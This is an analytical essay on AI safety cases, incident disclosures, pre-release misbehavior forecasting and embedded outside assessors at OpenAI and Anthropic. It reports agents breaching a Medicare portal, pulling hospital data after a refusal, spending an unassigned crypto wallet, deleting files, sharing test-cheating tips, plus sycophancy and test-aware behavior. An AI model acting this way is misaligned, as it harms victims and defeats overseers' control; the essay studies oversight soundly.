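Better emergency instructions, however, would have made no difference. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that the crew followed their drills and turned toward the nearest suitable airfield, but the fire was in a part of the aircraft that they couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning. Only fixing the design beforehand could have saved them, and Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have led to this. On this account,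 the safety case, written for auditors, was more important for preventing the disaster than the crew's emergency instructions, even though the actual safety case was so bad.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and less dependent on outside contractors. He also objected to audits that check only whether people followed a process. Britain's military still uses safety cases, and the UK government's manual for writing them has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example.

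AI companies could easily apply one lesson by beginning a safety case with the number of serious risks that remain unresolved and the name of the person who accepted each one. A reader with five minutes would then see the most important gap first. Outside reviewers would also be less likely to approve the document without noticing that part of the work was missing.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

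Inquiries investigate disasters, so they reveal little about bad documents that weren't followed by an accident. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 aircraft fleets have poor safety cases, and that 1% of fleets suffer a disaster whether their safety case is good or poor. Investigators would examine ten disasters and find a poor safety case in about six of them. Each inquiry might reasonably criticize the document, but together they wouldn't show that poor documents made a disaster more likely. Showing that would also require reading the safety cases of fleets that had no disaster.

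Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. Le Coze and Dupré, in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?*, include this "retrospective fallacy" among the problems that make disasters hard to learn from. The engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015 now seems prophetic, but Boeing's engineers must have raised many other concerns that turned out not to matter. This objection applies less to the evidence against the Nimrod safety case, because people could have seen at the time that 40% of the hazards were still open.

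These industries also have much more stable technology than AI. The first Nimrod entered service in 1969, and regulators first certified the 737 in 1967. A hospital can use a surgical checklist for years after a trial because patients' bodies stay the same. AI companies release new models so often that they could replace every model in a two-year trial of their runbooks before the trial ended. The effect sizes from surgery and factories are therefore a poor guide to what the same kinds of document would achieve at an AI company.

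The 737 MAX is a partial exception, because its documents became outdated when the technology changed. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful but didn't update all the paperwork that went to the regulator. An AI developer can make a comparable change in an afternoon by giving an agent permission to send payments or delete files. If nobody revises the safety assessment and the runbook at the same time, both will be out of date.

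## AI incidents set against the system cards published before them

Congressional investigators could compare what Boeing told its regulator with what its engineers wrote to one another. Readers can make a rougher comparison for AI by checking OpenAI's published accounts of several incidents against what it had told the public beforehand. The table covers five of these incidents.

| Incident | Did OpenAI name the behavior in advance? | Did it give a rate? | What should have caught or contained it | What changed afterward |
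|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered its users (April 2025) | Only as something its models should avoid | No, since no launch test measured it | Launch review | New tests for flattery, and behavior problems can now block a launch |
| An internal agent took hospital data from a government website (June 2026) | No release card covered the agent | No | Limits on internet access, monitoring of internal runs | No live internet during training or tests, wider monitoring |
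| An internal agent breached an Australian Medicare portal (June 2026) | No release card covered the agent | No | The same, plus a procedure for telling the victim | An Australian taskforce and review |
| Agents filled a German wiki with messages (from May 2026) | OpenAI says it had shared similar cases | None in press accounts | Limits on internet access, monitoring of internal runs | A framework for disclosing incidents |
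| GPT-5.6 deleted users' files (July 2026) | Yes, OpenAI had warned of the risk | None in press accounts | Users' permission settings and backups | Not reported |

The entries on what should have caught each problem are partly inference, because OpenAI keeps most of its internal procedures private.

### A model that flattered its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

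OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Automated tests covered skills such as math and coding, and the model's personality. Safety tests mainly covered ways a malicious user could do harm. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. A small number of users also tried it, and OpenAI looked at data such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some staff said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI launched the model based on the user trial, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

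The trial was a poor check for flattery, because people often enjoy it. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and it thinks they probably made the model more agreeable. The same kind of rating may therefore have contributed to the flattery and made it harder to detect in the trial.

A system card would probably not have helped. OpenAI writes cards for big launches, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. A card based on the tests it ran could have been accurate and still reassuring. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy, but the launch process didn't test for it.

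The best warning was a few experienced testers' unease, the kind of evidence Power feared auditing would displace. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable such doubts usually are.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and it says this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI recognized the problem, since flattery doesn't trigger an alert the way an outage does.

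OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression. It also promised to list known limitations when it announces smaller updates. The software developer Simon Willison, who had called the first statement "relatively thin", thought the longer one resembled a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025). The longer statement was written for outsiders, but like a document for operators, it records what each check found, who had doubts, and when the company acted.

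### Agents that no release card described

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had listed 19 incidents on a public disclosures page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later. Many involved agents that were in training or testing and not available to the public.

The Medicare breach is the best-documented incident. An internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, while researching medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal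 information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament. The breach took place on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the team emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

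About 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office, and OpenAI accounts for 83 of them. Better monitoring might have shortened the first 54 days. A runbook could more easily have shortened the next 29, when OpenAI knew about the breach and hadn't told the victim. The runbook would need a deadline, a named person responsible, and a way to reach somebody who can act, with a phone call if nobody answers the email. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had no such procedure, had a badly written one, or ignored the one it had, and each would need a different remedy.

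No release card would have warned the Australian government, because a release card describes the public model with its safeguards on. Developers could close this gap in coverage. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, includes results from monitoring the company's internal use.

In another June case, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. The model's written reasoning contained repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. A second model, which OpenAI was using to grade the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. Forlini notes that the way graders assess an agent can affect whether it repeats the behavior. If a developer uses such grades in training, a good mark for breaking a rule makes the agent more likely to break it again.

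On June 26, a third agent, from the GPT-5.6 family, made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. The agent had considered whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned".

In the two June cases that Forlini describes in most detail, the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning from the start. OpenAI says it has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluation runs, which implies that it hadn't monitored all of them before. The nonprofit evaluator METR keeps a database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, in which 25 cases involve an agent that both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. METR judges that routine monitoring could have caught every case in the database if companies had used it.

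Somebody also has to pass on what the monitoring finds. The most serious of OpenAI's 2026 incidents involved an internal-only model and the AI company Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that one team saw early signs in late May but that their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who handled the response in July.

### Warnings without a number

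OpenAI did name one of the five problems beforehand. In July 2026 several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, notes that this happened despite earlier warnings from OpenAI. (The entry's summary is AI-generated from news coverage, so it is better evidence that the complaints existed than of exactly what went wrong.)

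The warning was correct, but users also needed to know how often the problem would happen, because its urgency depends on how many tasks they run. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes something important once in 100,000 tasks, an invented figure. A programmer who gives it 20 tasks a day would expect one such deletion in almost 14 years. A company with 5,000 such programmers would expect one every day, and should make the agent ask before deleting anything.

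SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were using the site to share tips on cheating in the company's tests.

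OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's explanation for leaving it out: the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Omitting similar incidents is reasonable in a list of the kinds of thing that can go wrong, but readers who want to know how often they go wrong need the repeats included.

Eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

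A public commitment can also be too vague to check. Fortune (2026) describes a February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Outside safety experts said that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's published framework for extra safeguards against misalignment, and that the company hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could. Staff who must decide whether to turn on a safeguard need a procedure that defines how long a "long period" is.

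### Nineteen incidents and no rate

If the "billions" of runs OpenAI reviewed were two billion, the 19 incidents on its list would amount to about one in 100 million runs. A developer would need about 300 million test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that rare. This helps explain why a system card based on thousands of prompts can miss such events.

But the calculation is almost meaningless as an estimate of OpenAI's safety. The company chose which cases to publish, and the wiki episode shows that it left out at least one. Its review may have missed others. The runs also ranged from short questions to agents that worked for days with internet access, and only some of them had any opportunity to break into a government website.

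Comparing companies is harder still. A developer that searches its records and publishes 19 incidents looks worse than one that never searches. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same problem, since METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies failed to catch or report. The reports are useful for showing what can happen and how a company responded. To make comparative predictions from them, researchers would need every developer to apply the same search to a known number of similar runs.

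### The same model in a different setting

Even a carefully measured rate applies only to the system as tested. Suppose a chatbot on its developer's website has a safeguard for questions about how to vote, but the safeguard is inactive when other companies use the developer's paid API to build the model into their own products.

If 5% of answers are wrong on the website and 20% through the interface (both figures are invented), someone who tested only the interface would report four times the error rate that website visitors get. Testing only the website would give 5%, and a company building a voting guide might wrongly rely on that figure.

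A single figure for the chatbot would mislead some readers, because a voter needs the rate for the website, while a company building a voting guide needs the rate for the developer interface and a list of the safeguards it has to supply itself. In its rapid repair to GPT-4o, OpenAI altered the behavior of an otherwise identical model by changing the system prompt. A card should therefore list the instructions, filters and tools that were in place for each result.

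### Forecasting bad behavior before release

The most direct test of claim accuracy comes from OpenAI itself. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. Their method has four main steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
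2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Use another model to grade the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about the use of a tool.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They also compared their forecasts with a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards, which uses prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the test is a poor measure of how common a problem is, but a reader could reasonably expect a model that does worse on it to do worse in real use.

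The table gives some of GPT-5.4's results. The test results are percentages of unsafe answers, and the other figures are rates per 100,000 answers.

| Type of unsafe answer | System card test, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Real use, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real use, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% to 21.0% | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
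| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% to 0.0% | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The card's test suggests that OpenAI had eliminated the problem of non-violent wrongdoing, but the real rate hardly changed. For violent wrongdoing, the test results got slightly worse while the results in real use got considerably better, and the forecast was exactly right.

Across three launches and nine kinds of unsafe content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the card's test in seven. Three of the test's six misses were for extremism, where none of the four models gave an unsafe answer on the test, so it could not detect a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the test in seven out of ten. The test is therefore better than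 its overall score suggests, but a reader who used it to compare two models would still sometimes pick the wrong one. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, unsafe sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers in real use, a change the simulation also got wrong.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, those forecasts would be between about 7 and 15.

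The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, and estimate that a perfect copy would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

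Forecasts were too low for at least eight kinds of unsafe content. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 and the actual rate was 32.1. A company deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer forecasts that were too high.

Another approach, which takes little effort, is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates had changed a lot. Those categories matter most, though nobody knows in advance which they will be.

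The team had registered its predictions publicly, which makes it harder to adjust a forecast to fit the result. It filed the first set before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 and a revised set in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later found two errors in its analysis, and correcting them made its method look weaker. The final comparison with the card's test still favored the simulation (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

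Even the "real" rates include only what the grading model detected. If it misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are half what they should be. For a typical category, the rates also varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, so a rate that was correct at launch may be wrong two months later. This variation is possibly due to OpenAI adjusting system prompts and other settings.

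OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The method would not have helped predict the Medicare breach. Its main results cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations, not agents. Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what happened when they ran a program or opened a website. Letting an unreleased model do these things for real could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

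Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a judge shown a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the team gave the imitating model more information, such as a copy of the code the agent had been working on. The simulations can look realistic, but there is much less evidence on whether they produce accurate forecasts for agents.

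### Models that recognize tests

AI tests can undercount misbehavior if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as either real use or a test. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, and wrongly labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, so they were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

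The clues that a model was being tested were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. These clues matter more in a test of honesty than in a math test, because a model that knows it is being tested can pass an honesty test by behaving well only during the test. On a math test, it still has to find the answer.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it thinks a request is real and in 0.1% when it thinks it is a test. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 0.11%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.4% of the time, the rate will be about 0.95%. The system card would understate the problem by a factor of almost nine, and running ten times as many prompts would make the measurement more precise without correcting the error.

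That is close to the worst case, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If only those 26.8% had affected its behavior, the developer in the example would have measured 0.76% instead of about 1%, a much smaller error. But a model may also recognize a test without writing this down, so the true effect could lie anywhere between this estimate and the near-worst case. The effect could also differ between models, which would distort a comparison of their cards.

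Drawing test prompts from real conversations greatly reduces the problem, but outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The forecasts based on WildChat were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, they also predicted which of two models would do better on a given problem 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

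This is quite good for conversations that are two or three years old, and any researcher who can pay for access to a model could do it. But it works worst for the kind of failure behind most of the 2026 incidents. For six problems that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misrepresenting how much work the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other problems. People in 2023 mostly asked ChatGPT questions, so their conversations contain few situations where a model could do what OpenAI's agents did in June 2026.

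## Outside assessors with access to internal documents

Outsiders need better evidence than old public chats to judge agents that a developer runs internally. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit *embedded assessors*, people from outside organizations who work inside a developer and read some of what its staff read.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for giving outside assessors this access. Apollo, a lab that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to worrying behavior. Those procedures, if they are written down,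 are in operator documents. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, since OpenAI made it an embedded assessor seven weeks later. But the Medicare breach supports the argument, because testing a public model would not have revealed that OpenAI would take 29 days to tell the victim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR was reading unpublished Anthropic documents well before it worked on site at the company. For its review of a 2025 risk report, METR received internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and judged that it generally represented its evidence clearly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that access included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's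 internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR was harsher in May. Anthropic had argued, partly on the basis of a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

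The miscount was probably the survey's smallest problem. In a hypothetical survey where all 20 respondents said no, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the share of similar staff who would say yes would be about 17%. With 19 respondents, it would be about 18%. More importantly, a report can reach a correct conclusion without adequate evidence, and a reader who waits to see whether the conclusion holds up won't notice.

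On October 15 Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a six-person METR team. Dmytro Syzov (2026), summarizing the terms for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

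METR published two documents about Anthropic on November 5. The assessment behind them began in August under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so they don't show how the narrower October terms work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, spent mostly on estimating how much faster Anthropic's research was going and how much of the increase was due to AI.

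### The public report and the private one

The assessment allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

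The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the uncertainty. METR's own analysis of benchmark scores gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress. If Anthropic's estimate was 1.97 and its margin of error was proportionally as wide, the true factor had about a 46% chance of being above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was on the high side would reduce that chance, but calling a factor above 2 "plausible" is still very different from saying "not yet".

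The omission affected a safety judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's reason for them was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable if faster AI development is itself dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead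 would give the same reason.

Internal evidence can be misleading too. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. An outsider who saw only the polls would have formed a much worse estimate than someone who had read the public report.

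The private risk report was also written for auditors, though it contained more information. METR has published no comparison of Anthropic's runbooks with its system cards. METR's findings are evidence of how much information editing can remove from a developer's public account, but they don't show whether it would have learned more from the instructions for on-call staff.

### OpenAI's four pilots

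In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The table gives the terms that differ, based on each group's announcement and on OpenAI's descriptions as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

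| Assessor | Question | Access | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some staff | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from during training, records of runs, monitoring records | Covers one training run in the first phase |
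| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Can analysis of a model's internals improve the monitoring of training? | Model internals | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

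The limit on Transluce matters because in 2026 internal models took the hospital data, breached the Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same tendency in an internal-only model, it couldn't tell the public. It would have to rely on the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

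Goodfire's work is closer to an operator document, since OpenAI's researchers will use it to fix problems during training. It may do more than the other three to improve the models, though the public may learn less from it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December. The four pilots therefore have no findings yet to compare with OpenAI's system cards. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident and published a report in August 2026.

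Critics object most to the limits on the assessors' access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time.

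Slack messages would be especially useful for comparing written procedures with practice. GitLab's two engineers switched model providers in November 2024 without written steps, and an assessor who read only the runbook would have wrongly concluded that nobody knew how. Assessors probably make the opposite error more often, believing that staff follow a procedure they have abandoned. For example, a runbook may require staff to escalate every suspicious action by an agent, while their messages show that they stopped doing so months ago.

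### Staff who might talk to an assessor

A week before Anthropic's October announcement, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

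Outsiders can't tell from the public statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a serious concern. The effect on candor depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

A small change in each person's willingness to talk can make a large difference. Suppose that ten employees know about a problem and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does so is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, it falls to 40%. If the employees stay just as willing but only two of the ten have approval to talk, it falls to 36%. (All the inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently.)

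OpenAI has a fair argument for checking what employees say before an assessor publishes it. Employees can be wrong, like the Boeing engineer who told a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately after a sensor failure. But under Apollo's terms, OpenAI decides whether to confirm a statement about itself, and Apollo's main protection is its right to say publicly that OpenAI declined to do so.

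David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Few people would know better than Robinson what the reports left out. But readers can't tell from a general complaint about culture which sentence of a system card to doubt, so his complaint is a reason for an outside review but a poor substitute for one.

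### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Researchers have studied bank supervision for decades and can test their predictions against a long record of failures, which AI researchers lack.

US examiners give each bank CAMEL ratings, from 1 (best) to 5, for its capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity (its ability to pay out cash). Banks also file standardized accounts every quarter. In *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared the ratings with a statistical model that used only these accounts. If examiners had not visited a bank for more than about two quarters, the model usually predicted the bank's survival better than the ratings did.

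*Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Allen Berger, Sally Davies and Mark Flannery, 2000) found that supervisors' assessments of large US bank holding companies generally predicted changes in performance less accurately than stock and bond markets did. Supervisors may have done better when their inspections were recent. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that was useful to the other.

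Inside access is valuable, but its value fades within months. AI findings probably become outdated sooner. METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models appeared 113 days after that date. If a finding has a 10% chance each month of becoming obsolete, it has a 53% chance of still being true after six months. If the company changes twice as fast, that chance falls to 28%.

The bank studies also suggest that documents written for auditors can be quite useful. Filed accounts were more useful than an old inspection because every bank reported the same quantities, under the same definitions, four times a year. System cards have none of these features. The accounts may also have been accurate partly because banks knew an examiner would check them. If so, they would soon become less useful if the regulator stopped inspecting.

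Anthropic's comparison is weakest on authority. US banks must by law open their books to examiners, and obstructing an examination is a crime. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and describes itself as funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

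These objections are strong if METR is supposed to stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous, but they matter less if its job is to inform the public. Unlike bank examiners, whose ratings are confidential, METR can publish its conclusions and complain about redactions. However, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public one.

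### Is there anything to audit yet?

A bank examiner can check whether a loan is in default, but an AI assessor may struggle to find a claim that definite. In September 2026, before either company had announced its terms, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature.

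Cotra still wants outside assessors to have access inside companies. They would form hypotheses about the risks, look for evidence, and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy a method that worked, and scientists with less to gain from moving quickly could join the debate. Readers could also judge the assessors, which would make it harder for a company to choose friendly ones. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this ideal. By the same standard, the November assessment of Anthropic fell well short, because readers had to take so much on trust.

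Apollo will examine four claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this, though finding none would prove little if the search was narrow. Cotra's objection applies much more to another claim, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Before anyone can test that, OpenAI and Apollo have to agree on who would do the detecting, with what tools, and how many misses are acceptable.

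There is a good case for starting audits before the claims are precise. METR found a miscounted answer and an overconfident sentence in reports that were far from ideal for auditing. Assessors who keep asking what a word means may also push companies to write claims that someone can check. The incidents are happening now, and records of them are easier to find while the staff involved still remember them. An early audit could reassure people more than it should, but an assessor can reduce that risk by listing the questions it couldn't answer, as Apollo says it will.

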